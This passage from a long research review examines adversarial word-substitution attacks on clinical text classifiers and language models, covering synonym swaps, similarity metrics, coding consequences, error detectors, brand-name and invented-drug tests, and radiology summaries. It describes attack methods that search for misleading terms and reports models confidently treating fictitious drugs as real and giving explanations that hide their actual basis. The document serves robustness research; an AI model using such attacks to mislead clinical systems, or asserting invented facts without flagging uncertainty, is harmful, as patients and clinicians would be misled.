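whatever the new words mean. TextFooler compares stretches of 15 words. One swap in such a stretch leaves a similarity of 0.93, and two leave 0.87. In a 300-word note, compared as a whole, one swap would leave 0.997.

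The models that attack programs use to check whether a text has kept its meaning can miss changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per article with random common words, and the average similarity to the original stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

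Automatic grammar checks are also unreliable. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct sentences and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to the wrong form. The checker that Morris and colleagues had used found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler may therefore have produced more bad grammar than the checker detected. Its high similarity threshold makes this more likely, because a different form of the same word usually scores higher than a true synonym.

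An automatic score for preserved meaning can change very little when an attack has looser word choices. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) let BERT-Attack use more candidate words, including some less related to the originals. Its success rate against a BERT model that detects propaganda rose from 69% to 80%, while the meaning score fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

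Medical versions of these measures have similar limits. *Synthetic4Health* uses BioBERT embeddings to compare clinical letters with altered versions, but warns that high similarity doesn't guarantee the medical facts are right. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes errors that researchers can plant in clinical notes to test automatic measures. One error moves a sentence from the doctor's assessment and plan into the patient's history. Every word is still in the note, so a simple count of shared words can't detect the change. Another error adds an invented normal examination finding, which might even raise a score based on shared medical concepts.

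### Two experts rate medical texts

The most direct evidence on adversarial medical text comes from Mondal, who had two biomedical experts rate the output of BBAEG, the program that takes disease and drug synonyms from medical databases. For each dataset, the experts rated 100 altered texts from each of three attacks. They scored each text's "naturalness" from 1 to 5 and said whether it mentioned an adverse drug event. Accuracy is the share of their answers about adverse drug events that matched the original label.

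| Attack | Naturalness, tweets | Naturalness, case reports | Accuracy, tweets | Accuracy, case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.78 | 3.55 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| BAE | 3.95 | 3.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| BBAEG | 4.23 | 4.56 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

BBAEG's lead over the other programs on both measures is plausible because BBAEG draws on medical sources. The experts also found texts with synonym swaps more natural than texts with misspellings.

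The high naturalness scores are harder to interpret because the experts gave a single score for both grammar and similarity in meaning to the original. This invites the generous answers that Morris and colleagues warn about, and the experts didn't have to judge whether a clinician would have written the text. In one sentence, for example, BBAEG replaced "clozapine for schizophrenia" with "Clozapinum for dementia Praecox", which a rater could find grammatical and close in meaning but outdated.

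The accuracy scores have a clearer meaning, but Mondal gives no comparable score for unaltered texts, so we can't tell how many of the experts' errors the alterations caused. Experts can also classify a text correctly despite some changes in meaning, because a sentence can still clearly describe a harmful drug reaction after the drug's name has changed.

With only two experts, the averages could also depend heavily on who they were. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had two board-certified clinicians judge 197 altered medical exam questions. One called 54.8% of them semantically valid and the other 36.5%. Their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The edits followed fixed rules, and many deliberately changed a clinical fact, so the percentages are weak evidence about synonym swaps, but the disagreement shows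 how much ratings can depend on the expert.

### From reviews to clinical notes

Altered words could be easier or harder to notice in clinical notes than in reviews. A note might say "c/o LBP x2 wks", meaning that the patient complains of lower back pain that has lasted two weeks. Readers expect missing words and odd grammar in such notes, so they might not notice the clumsy wording that reveals many altered reviews. A terse note also gives readers less context for spotting a wrong term. But specialists know which terms their colleagues use, and may notice an outdated or foreign name that a general reader would take for ordinary jargon.

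Many diseases and drugs also have several accepted names, whereas few words mean exactly the same as "riveting". A careful attacker should therefore find it easier to preserve the meaning of a diagnosis than the tone of a review. That advantage disappears if the program chooses words only for how well they fit the sentence. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on research papers, gives an example where TextFooler replaced "model" with "paragon", which most researchers would find strange. BERT-Attack's version of the same sentence has "explicit" where TextFooler's has "implicit". These words are opposites, but both are normal in a technical paper.

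Language models can now rewrite whole notes in fluent prose, which removes much of the awkwardness of older attacks, but a fluent rewrite can still change the content. In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025), three trained nurses marked the important medical content in 26 discharge notes and in versions rewritten by language models. The best method preserved 79% of the medical concepts and had a hallucination rate, a measure of invented content, of 20%. These rates don't apply to the lumbago example, because rewriting a whole note gives a model many more chances to make mistakes than swapping one term. But they show the risk of relying on an instruction alone to preserve the content. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), for instance, asked a language model to swap the gender in clinical texts while "making no other changes".

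Researchers have used better methods to question clinical readers about machine-written notes, though not about adversarial ones. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, two physicians reviewed 30 genuine sections of hospital notes mixed with 30 written by a language model. The same design could test whether an altered note looks genuine.

To test whether meaning was preserved, *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* gave medical students the genuine text, the generated text and the patient's diagnosis. The students chose among seven descriptions, which distinguished text that had only lost some detail, text that had changed but still fitted the diagnosis, and text that contradicted the diagnosis. A rater using such a scale could accept "lumbago" for "back pain", but could record that "dementia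 praecox" is outdated only if the form also asked about naturalness, so a full test would need both kinds of question.

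## When does a changed clinical term change the correct answer?

"Alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence" were separate diagnoses in the main US psychiatric manual until 2013, and US hospitals still use different billing codes for them, even though they may look like two names for the same problem. A classifier that changes its answer when "abuse" is replaced with "dependence" may be responding to a real difference, but not necessarily for a good reason.

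### Abuse and dependence

Under DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (1994), a patient had alcohol dependence after meeting at least three of seven criteria within 12 months. Alcohol abuse required only one of four other criteria, such as drinking in hazardous situations. A dependence diagnosis ruled out an abuse diagnosis, so swapping the terms replaced one diagnosis with another that the patient could not also have.

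*DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders*, an article by the group that revised these definitions, explains why the fifth edition merged abuse and dependence. Nearly half of all abuse cases rested on a single criterion, most often hazardous use. Someone who met two dependence criteria and no abuse criteria had no diagnosis, even though that condition could be more serious than abuse. The group examined 39 articles covering over 200,000 people and found that, except for legal problems, all the abuse and dependence criteria appeared to reflect the same underlying condition. Neither set was consistently milder.

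DSM-5 (2013) has a single diagnosis for problem drinking, alcohol use disorder. It dropped legal problems from the criteria and added craving, for a total of 11 criteria. According to *Genetics of substance use disorders*, a patient who meets two or three has a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one.

For a model that assigns billing codes, swapping "abuse" and "dependence" changes the correct answer, because ICD-10-CM still has separate codes for them. The American Psychiatric Association's *As Ordered in the DSM-5 Classification* matches mild alcohol use disorder to F10.10, the code for alcohol abuse, and moderate or severe disorder to F10.20, the code for alcohol dependence. The CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027*, in force since October 2026, require coders to assign only the dependence code when a note mentions both.

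The effect on opioid risk is less clear. In the codes, dependence is the more severe condition, but a doctor may write "alcohol abuse" loosely for any heavy drinking. If severity affects the risk, replacing "abuse" with "dependence" should raise it or leave it unchanged. In Finlayson and colleagues' example, the label instead went from "High" to "Low". Unless the other swap, to "lumbago", caused the change, their hypothetical classifier responded to a real distinction in the wrong direction.

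A developer could check whether a real classifier tracks severity by also testing it on the newer names. It should score "alcohol abuse" about the same as "mild alcohol use disorder", and "alcohol dependence" about the same as "severe alcohol use disorder". If it rated "alcohol dependence" low risk and "severe alcohol use disorder" high risk, it would be reacting to the wording.

### Back pain and lumbago

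"Lumbago" means low back pain, so it is narrower than "back pain", which can also mean pain higher up. CISMeF's *Low back pain*, an entry in an online catalogue of health terms, lists "lumbago" as a synonym. It also gives the definition from ICD-11, the newest international list of diagnoses, which covers pain between the bottom of the ribs and the folds under the buttocks.

The US codes follow the same division. AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Low back pain, unspecified M54.50* places lumbago without further detail under M54.50, while Unbound Medicine's *M54.9* (2026) places back pain without further detail under M54.9. Changing "low back pain" to "lumbago" therefore keeps the code, but changing "back pain" to "lumbago" may change it. The second swap also makes the note false if the pain is between the shoulder blades. For opioid risk, the location of the pain probably matters much less than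 how long it has lasted and which drugs the patient takes.

The correct code for the same text can change over time. In October 2021, three codes replaced M54.5, the single code for low back pain, according to *Low Back Pain Diagnosis Coding Update* (2022) from AAPM&R, a US academy of rehabilitation doctors. A model trained only on older records could return a code that is no longer valid.

Official lists also differ in which terms they group together. ICD-11 includes low back strain under low back pain, but ICD-10-CM gives it a separate code. Two terms with the same code can also suggest different problems to a doctor. The ICD-10-CM code M54.50 covers both "lumbago" and "loin pain", but British doctors often use "loin pain" for pain from a kidney.

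Other phrases look even more interchangeable but still differ in meaning. The CDC guidelines distinguish "chronic pain" from "chronic pain syndrome" and, for type 2 diabetes, "resolved" from "in remission". A program with a general list of synonyms could easily make either swap and count it as harmless.

### A scale from spelling to a different drug

Swaps range from a change of spelling to a change of drug. The table gives an example of each step and covers two tasks: deciding whether a note reports a harmful drug reaction, and assigning its billing codes. The answers are inferred from the meanings of the terms, assuming the rest of the note stays the same.

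| Type of swap | Example | Is the note still true? | Drug-reaction label | Billing codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "anemia" to "anaemia" | Yes | Same | Same |
| Exact synonym | "low back pain" to "lumbago" | Yes | Same | Same |
| Outdated name | "schizophrenia" to "dementia praecox" | Yes, for a reader who knows the old name | Same | Same |
| Narrower term | "pulmonary eosinophilia" to "Loeffler syndrome" | Only if the patient has that form | Same | May change |
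| Related condition | "atrial fibrillation" to "atrial flutter" | No | Same | Change |
| Different drug | "metformin" to "methotrexate" | No | Same | May change |

The outdated name doesn't change the correct label, but it can lead to a mistake. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for dementia, and a model that reacts to the word "dementia" might assign one of them to a patient with schizophrenia. A young doctor who had never seen the old name could make the same error.

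Replacing a term with a narrower one adds a claim that was not in the original note. "Loeffler syndrome", for example, could make a lasting illness look like the mild, short-lived form. The reverse swap leaves the note true but less informative. A test should therefore record the direction of each swap as well as the two terms.

Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter are both abnormal rhythms of the heart's upper chambers. Replacing one term with the other changes the correct answer for a classifier that names the rhythm, but not for one that only has to detect an abnormal rhythm.

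When one drug name replaces another, the correct codes depend on the rest of the note. Metformin lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, while methotrexate treats cancer and some autoimmune diseases. Under the CDC guidelines, a coder adds a code for the long-term use of oral diabetes drugs. Replacing metformin with methotrexate could remove the reason for that code, but the diabetes code would stay if the note still named the disease.

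The drug-reaction label stays the same throughout the table because it doesn't depend on which drug or disease was involved. Mondal used this task to test BBAEG, so a swap to the wrong drug could have counted as a fair attack. The same swap would be a poor test of a model that checks prescriptions, because the right answer would have changed.

Replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the correct label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes the weather and then says people should go out and have fun. Changing "great" weather to "bad" does not affect whether the sentence supports the claim that people should do something outdoors. Similarly, changing "mild" to "severe" in a description of a patient's asthma should change an urgency score but not the answer to whether the patient has asthma.

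### Two opposite errors

A model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer although the clinical meaning has not changed, and under-sensitive if it keeps its answer although the clinical meaning has changed. Because a change of meaning affects only some tasks, a test has to define the errors by the correct label. Suppose that a classifier $F$ gives the original note $x$ its correct label $y$, and that the correct label of the altered note $x'$ is $y'$. The errors are then

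$$\text{over-sensitive:} \quad y' = y \ \text{ but } \ F(x') \neq y,$$

$$\text{under-sensitive:} \quad y' \neq y \ \text{ but } \ F(x') = y.$$

Chen and colleagues use nearly the same definitions but call the errors fickleness and obstinacy. If there are more than two labels, a model can also make a mistake that fits neither definition. For example, when "atrial flutter" replaces "atrial fibrillation", the model may drop the old code but assign the code for a third condition.

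An example from general English shows under-sensitivity. A BERT model was given two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems and had to decide whether they meant the same thing. When Chen and colleagues changed "difference" to "sameness" in one question, BERT still classified the pair as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

A test with only one kind of swap can give a useless model a perfect score. If a test has 100 swaps that should leave the label unchanged and 100 that should change it, a model that ignores clinical terms never changes its answer, so it gets the first 100 right and the second 100 wrong. A model that changes its answer whenever any word changes does the reverse. Both score 50%, but on a test made up only of synonyms, the first model would score 100%.

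A similarity score can't replace the correct label in such a test, because the swap that should change the answer may be the smaller one, as with "hypertension" and "hypotension". "Atrial flutter" differs from "atrial fibrillation" by one word but is a different diagnosis, while "lumbago" means "low back pain" but shares no words with it. A model that keeps its answer for every change up to the size of the lumbago swap will also keep it for the flutter swap. This is one reason why training a model to ignore changes in wording can make it miss changes in meaning.

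A person has to decide the correct label for each altered note, because word lists and official tables are not enough. The American Psychiatric Association table lists its codes twice, in different orders, and one of the two lists gives mild cannabis use disorder the code for alcohol abuse. A program that took its answers from that list would mark a model's correct answer as wrong.

A clinician would catch that mistake, but clinicians also disagree. MEDEC, the collection of medical texts with planted errors, includes 242 texts that both of its doctors checked. Ahmed and colleagues report that the doctors agreed 69.0% of the time on whether a text had an error and 57.9% of the time on which sentence was wrong. A sound test would ask several clinicians a question about the exact task, such as "Would you give this patient the same opioid-risk label?", and set aside the swaps they disagree on.

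### Software that looks for wrong terms

Software might help by finding terms that are normal medical language but wrong for the patient. Spell-checkers miss these because "methotrexate" is spelled correctly wherever it appears. You, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEmed*, built a system for the job from several copies of a language model. In its main version, the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system works in stages:

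1. A language model breaks the note into three to five search queries, for example about a diagnosis or a drug.
2. Two copies of the model check the note separately. One receives passages from the Mayo Clinic's health website and the other from WebMD, a consumer health site. Each has instructions to presume that the note is correct unless it finds a clear error, and to name both the wrong term and the right one.
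3. If the two disagree, each responds to the other's argument.
4. Another copy acts as judge. It sees the arguments and passages from both websites, but not the note itself.
5. Fixed rules cancel alarms with weak support, such as those for which neither checker has named a wrong term and its replacement.

One of the fixed rules treats a broader or more specific term as a variant, not an error. That would suit "back pain" and "lumbago" in many notes, but could wrongly allow "Loeffler syndrome" for a patient with a lasting illness. As the paper describes the rules, this one should rarely if ever matter. It applies only when nobody has named a pair of terms, and an earlier rule has already cleared those notes.

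You et al. tested the system on 597 MEDEC texts based on medical exam questions, 311 of which contained an error. It correctly judged whether a text contained an error in 69.13% of cases, compared with the 52% it would have scored by calling every text wrong. Nearly a third of the errors concerned the patient's management, such as the next step in care, so the score covers more than the detection of swapped names.

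Ahmed and colleagues got higher accuracy with a simpler method. For each text, they searched the MEDEC training data for the ten most similar examples and added them, with their answers, to the model's instructions. They used all 925 test texts, including 328 real hospital notes, so their scores are not directly comparable with BLUEmed's. The last two columns of this table are partly calculated from other published figures.

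| System | Test texts | Accuracy | Errors caught | Correct texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUEmed's debate without the website passages | 597 | 55.9% | 80% | 70% |
| BLUEmed | 597 | 69.1% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 with similar examples | 925 | 72.9% | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5 with similar examples | 925 | 74.1% | 95% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had almost the same accuracy but made different mistakes. GPT-4.1 missed about 156 of the 475 errors and raised about 95 false alarms, while GPT-5 missed about 24 and raised about 216. Accuracy alone does not show this difference, or the difference between over-sensitive and under-sensitive classifiers.

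GPT-5's pattern would be a problem in a hospital. Such errors are probably much rarer there than in MEDEC, so most of the alarms would be false, as with readers' suspicions of altered reviews.

A newer model did not always do better. When You and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, BLUEmed's accuracy fell to 61.47%. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and no worked examples in the instructions, it reached 69.18%, slightly above the headline result. When the instructions included examples, Gemini flagged far more texts and accuracy dropped to 53.94%. The instructions evidently have to suit the model. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores don't show the limit of what software can now do.

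Whether a model catches an error also depends on the type of error. Ahmed and colleagues found that models rarely missed a simple swap of one name for another, and GPT-5 flagged 96% of the texts with drug errors. Models struggled more when they had to connect facts from several sentences, such as noticing that a treatment plan did not fit earlier test results.

These detectors, like a clinician who has only the altered note, can catch a changed term only if it conflicts with the rest of the note or with general medical knowledge. A good detector should therefore accept "lumbago", even if the swap misleads a classifier. It would also miss a change from "atrial fibrillation" to "atrial flutter" if the note didn't describe the ECG.

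## Are large language models less easily misled by a changed term?

Large language models learn from far more text than the small classifiers in the earlier attacks, and they usually perform well when one medical term replaces another with the same meaning. Their accuracy can still drop by a few points when only a drug's name changes. They also often treat a false term, such as the name of a drug that doesn't exist, as real.

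### A prompt instead of training

A general language model can classify notes without training on labelled examples. The user writes a prompt that contains the note and a question listing the allowed labels, such as "Is this patient's risk of opioid abuse (A) high or (B) low?" The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program compares the probabilities of "A" and "B".

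Alkaeed and colleagues used this method in their test of reworded medical questions. Their prompt ended with "Answer:", and they took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. If $P(k)$ is the probability of the letter $k$, the model's confidence in that option is

$$\frac{P(k)}{\sum_j P(j)},$$

where the sum covers only the option letters. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.20, with other tokens sharing the rest, the label is "high" with a confidence of 0.6. A changed term can move both probabilities, but the label changes only if "B" overtakes "A".

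A small fine-tuned classifier learns its task from one collection of labelled notes, so it can pick up shortcuts such as relying on a pain clinic's preference for "back pain". A prompted large language model wasn't trained on those labels, and its training text probably included glossaries and textbooks that define "lumbago". It can also write out its reasoning, including what a term means, before it chooses a label.

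The drawback is that the prompt's wording can also affect the answer, since the prompt is part of the input. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), another paper by the same lead author, reviews earlier tests of this. In one, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2.8% when only the order of the answer options changed. In another, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stayed close to their normal accuracy when single words were misspelled or replaced with synonyms.

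The required answer format also matters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) ran 60 triage cases under four conditions that kept the clinical facts fixed but varied the wording, the answer format or both. As its title indicates, some of the failures that such tests measure depend on the format as well as the model.

When a model can answer freely, someone also has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) compared diagnoses that models gave at different points in a conversation, and looked up both names in UMLS before counting a change. UMLS didn't cover every name, so the researchers compared the rest by their embeddings. Comparing spelling alone can count a synonym as a new diagnosis. If the researchers had done that for the remaining names, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to change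 its diagnosis would have risen by 22.2 percentage points on one set of cases and 4.5 on another.

### Brand names for generic names

"Tylenol" and "acetaminophen" name the same drug, so swapping them shouldn't change the answer to a medical question. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced generic names with brand names, about two per question. Two physicians then removed questions in which the swap had caused an error, such as replacing an intravenous drug with the brand name of a skin cream. That left 726 questions.

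Across 23 models, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. These are some of the results.

| Model | Original questions | With brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.6% | 84.9% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3 medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

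GPT-4o answered about 21 fewer questions correctly. This is a net figure, so more answers may have changed, with some going from wrong to right.

When Gallifant and colleagues asked directly which brand matched which generic drug, the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. This evidently didn't guarantee that they would give the same answer to a question when one name was swapped for the other.

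Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised test questions. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the exams, and found overlaps for 99.2% of the MedQA test questions but only 34.1% of the MedMCQA questions. If the swaps lowered accuracy by disrupting memorised questions, the loss should have been larger on MedQA, but it was larger on MedMCQA. They propose that the greater overlap protected the MedQA scores, perhaps because a model can still recognise a long question after one or two names change.

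The supporting evidence is that OLMo 1.7 7B, a model trained only on Dolma, lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. But it had scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing would give 25%, so its score had little room to fall. An eight-word overlap is also a loose sign of memorisation, because exam questions share many stock phrases.

Two other results fit better with the idea that models depend on familiar wording. Further medical training had raised the scores of two versions of Llama 3 8B to 80% and 85% on the original questions, but switching to brand names lowered those scores by 14 and 15 points, twice the drop for the version without that training. Brand names were also much rarer in Dolma, a collection of training text, where the median generic name occurred 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. This suggests that large models are misled for the same reason as small classifiers,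 because the name was rare in training.

All these models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the percentages are history, not an estimate for current ones.

### Drugs that don't exist

Replacing a generic drug name with a brand name can also remove a clue to the drug's class. Many generic names have endings that indicate the class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics or "-olol" for beta blockers, but brand names usually don't. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models rely on these endings.

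Researchers took 655 endings and other name parts from an American Medical Association list and put together a set of three drug names for nearly every one. In one set, "ampicillin" is a real drug, "dimicillin" joins an invented beginning to the real ending, and "dimiglimto" is entirely invented. The researchers searched the web to make sure that the invented names didn't belong to real drugs. They then gave the names to ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and several small medical models.

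In the first task, each model had to choose what the drug was from four options: the definition that fits the ending of the drug's name, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The second task was an open question, such as whether dimicillin is effective for a bacterial infection. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the reply treated the drug as real, and its judgements matched human annotators' in 92% of 300 cases.

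The models gave many more answers that fitted the name's ending for names like "dimicillin" than for names like "dimiglimto". In the multiple-choice task, this effect was stronger in larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models, than in those with 7 billion parameters. In the open questions, two small medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, often treated all three kinds of name as real, and some models accepted even "tablecillin".

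A pharmacist might also guess that "dimicillin" is an antibiotic, but would probably say that it was a guess. Among Gemini 3 Flash's replies that treated a fictitious drug as real, only 1.8% expressed any uncertainty. Mo and colleagues checked 70 such replies from various models, and 79% contained claims about real drugs, often because the model had taken the invented name for another name of an existing drug. They cite a 2026 study in which models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for drugs.

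These failures show under-sensitivity to a changed term, not trouble with synonyms. "Dimicillin" isn't another name for "ampicillin", so a model that accepts a note containing it has missed an error. A classifier that reacts to "lumbago" has the opposite problem, over-sensitivity.

### How much the ending contributes

Mo and colleagues tested whether models also rely on the endings of real drug names. They took 653 names, replaced the beginning, the ending or both, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the right definition for each version.

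| | Real ending | Invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| Real beginning | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Invented beginning | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.80 over a wholly invented one. The real ending alone raises it by 0.60. The affix score is the ending's share of the total:

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending only}} - p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{neither}}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.75.$$

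By the same calculation, the beginning alone scores 0.125. The remaining 0.125 appears only when the real beginning and ending occur together, so it measures knowledge of the whole name. Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of invented parts. They assigned a drug to the highest-scoring source if it led by at least 0.1. If the real name didn't reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1, they recorded "no signal".

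The method needs access to a model's probabilities, and the researchers report these counts for only three models, all open and with about 7 billion parameters each. For the open questions, the scores use the probability that the model answers "yes".

| Model and task | Mainly the ending | Whole name | Mainly the beginning | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
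| OLMo 3, open question | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5, open question | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron3, open question | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

In the multiple-choice task, the ending was the main source for 18% of the drugs in OLMo 3 and about 31% in the other two models. The shares were smaller for open questions, where a drug's class isn't enough to answer well. Meditron3's 474 drugs without a signal are a special case because that model accepted almost any string of letters as a drug.

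Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by the institute that built OLMo, takes "no signal" to mean that the model showed little sign of knowing about the drug. That is probably right for many drugs in that category, but the category also includes drugs whose results varied widely between the ten sets of invented parts. Ai2 adds that OLMo relied more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rare in its training text. Mo and colleagues found a modest correlation of this kind in the multiple-choice task (−0.21) and no statistically significant one in the open questions.

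Relying on the ending of a drug's name often gives the right answer. When Qwen2.5 wrote out its multiple-choice answers, it was right for 80% of the drugs it identified mainly by the ending and 79% of those it identified by the whole name. But this can fail when drugs with the same ending work differently. OLMo's affix score for "antazoline" was 2.27, which means the ending raised the probability more with an invented beginning than with the real one. When asked about antazoline, OLMo described how a different drug, naphazoline, works. A model that relies on endings might also keep its answer when one drug replaces another with the same ending, although Mo and colleagues didn't test such swaps in clinical notes.

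The researchers also traced the effect inside OLMo and found a pattern in the numbers of one early layer that they could strengthen or weaken. Weakening it switched 84% of the answers that had strongly favoured the drug definition to "non-existent drug", and strengthening it switched 76% of the answers that had strongly favoured "non-existent drug" to the drug definition. The pattern therefore helps to cause the answers. How the tokeniser split a name had no significant relation to the affix score.

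### What written reasoning changes

When asked to reason through the evidence before answering, the models accepted fewer fictitious drugs but also rejected slightly more real ones. Part of the benefit therefore came from a general shift towards answering "no", not from a better ability to tell real drugs from fictitious ones.

The written explanations also did not reliably show how the models reached their answers. Mo and colleagues gave three models 70 invented names with real endings and asked them to choose a definition and explain the choice. Qwen2.5 chose the definition that fitted the ending 41 times but mentioned the ending in only 8 of those explanations. Meditron3 chose it 42 times and mentioned the ending twice. OLMo mentioned the ending more often, in 12 of 26 cases. A clinician who checks a model's explanation may therefore find nothing odd in it even when the model based its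 answer on a few letters.

Names can mislead models in other ways. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked small or older models about 220 traditional Chinese medicines and found that the models often took the names literally. When shown lists of ingredients, half of which were wrong, the models judged about 50% correctly, no better than guessing. Adding entries from the official Chinese drug reference to the prompt raised one model's accuracy to 82%.

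### Rewording and newer models

Researchers have mostly tested newer models by changing whole sentences instead of single terms. In the triage study described earlier, Gourabathina and colleagues also found that the models already recommended too much care and that rewording the text made this worse. In a clinic, such errors would cause unnecessary visits and tests more often than missed emergencies.

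*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received summaries of clinical trials and a question about the treatment, phrased either positively, such as "Does X work for Y?", or negatively, such as "Does X not work for Y?" The evidence was the same for both phrasings, so both answers should have drawn the same conclusion. Another model judged whether they did.

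Yun and colleagues found that the positive and negative questions led to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they asked the positive question twice in the same words. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation between answers, and the change of wording added about 4 percentage points. Researchers who don't repeat the original question could easily attribute all of the disagreement to the wording. Yun and colleagues also compared technical with plain language, which is closer to a term swap, and found that this did not significantly change the effect of asking a positive or negative question.

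Medical training doesn't reliably make language models more stable either. Among the 16 small models that Alkaeed and colleagues tested, several medical versions were among the least affected by rewording, but so were some general ones. Medical training also didn't always improve accuracy. A medical version of Qwen 3 scored 72% on MedQA questions, compared with 56% for the general version, but a medical relative of Llama scored 59% on another set of questions, compared with 80% for the general Llama 3.1. The models' stated probabilities weren't a reliable guide to whether their answers were right. One version of Qwen 2.5 had an average confidence of 90% on MedQA but was right 40% of the time.

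Some tests include changed terms but don't report results in a form that answers the question. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, medical questions with misspelled terms, confusing abbreviations and other noise, and measured how similar each model's replies were before and after the change. Two long replies can be very similar and still name different diagnoses, so the similarity score doesn't measure how often a label would have changed.

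### Changed terms in radiology reports

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed individual terms but asked the models for summaries rather than labels. They replaced up to 1, 4 or 16 terms per report in 300 CT and MRI reports with others that changed the meaning, such as "severe" for "mild". Six models then rewrote the reports' conclusions for patients. The models had only the altered reports, so a faithful summary had to reflect the changes.

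GPT-5-mini, the best model overall, reflected all the changes in about 40% of its summaries and some of them in another 42% to 43%. Because some reports had many changes, the share of individual terms that a model missed is more informative.

| Type of term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty, such as "cannot exclude" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
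| Disease or abnormality | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The models' summaries reflected most changes of disease but more often missed changes to words describing a problem's location, its severity or the radiologist's certainty. GPT-5-mini missed changes involving "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases. When the researchers deleted whole statements from the reports, GPT-5-mini's summaries reflected the deletion almost 90% of the time.

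The scoring may have caused some of the misses. Another model, GPT-5, listed the differences between the summaries of the original and altered reports, and a program searched that list for the replaced terms. A summary that expressed the change in plain words could have counted as a miss if the list didn't use the medical term. Judging such summaries is also hard for people. Two radiologists agreed only moderately with each other on the broader quality ratings, and GPT-5 agreed with them about as well.

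The study tested summarising, and an error in a summary wouldn't always change a classifier's label. A summary that drops "severe" has lost information, but a classifier that only had to detect gallbladder disease would still have the right label. The study also used no synonyms, so it can't show whether "lumbago" would mislead these models. The failures it found resemble under-sensitivity, since the summaries didn't reflect a change in the input's meaning.

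The right response to a false term depends on the task. In Paschali and colleagues' test, a model succeeded if it repeated the false term, because it was supposed to report what the text said, while in Mo and colleagues' test it succeeded if it objected to one. A tendency to accept the text as written could therefore help a model in the first test and hurt it in the second.

### Could a search find a misleading swap?

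The tests of synonyms and rewording above used fixed rules or general instructions, so they don't measure the worst case. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) did search for terms that mislead a model, but in the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Their program replaced a wrong option with another drug or disease name, chosen from lists of over 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The program had access only to the model's answers, not its probabilities.

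The program didn't pick names evenly. If $h_j$ is the distance between the embeddings of name $j$ and the correct answer, the chance of picking that name was

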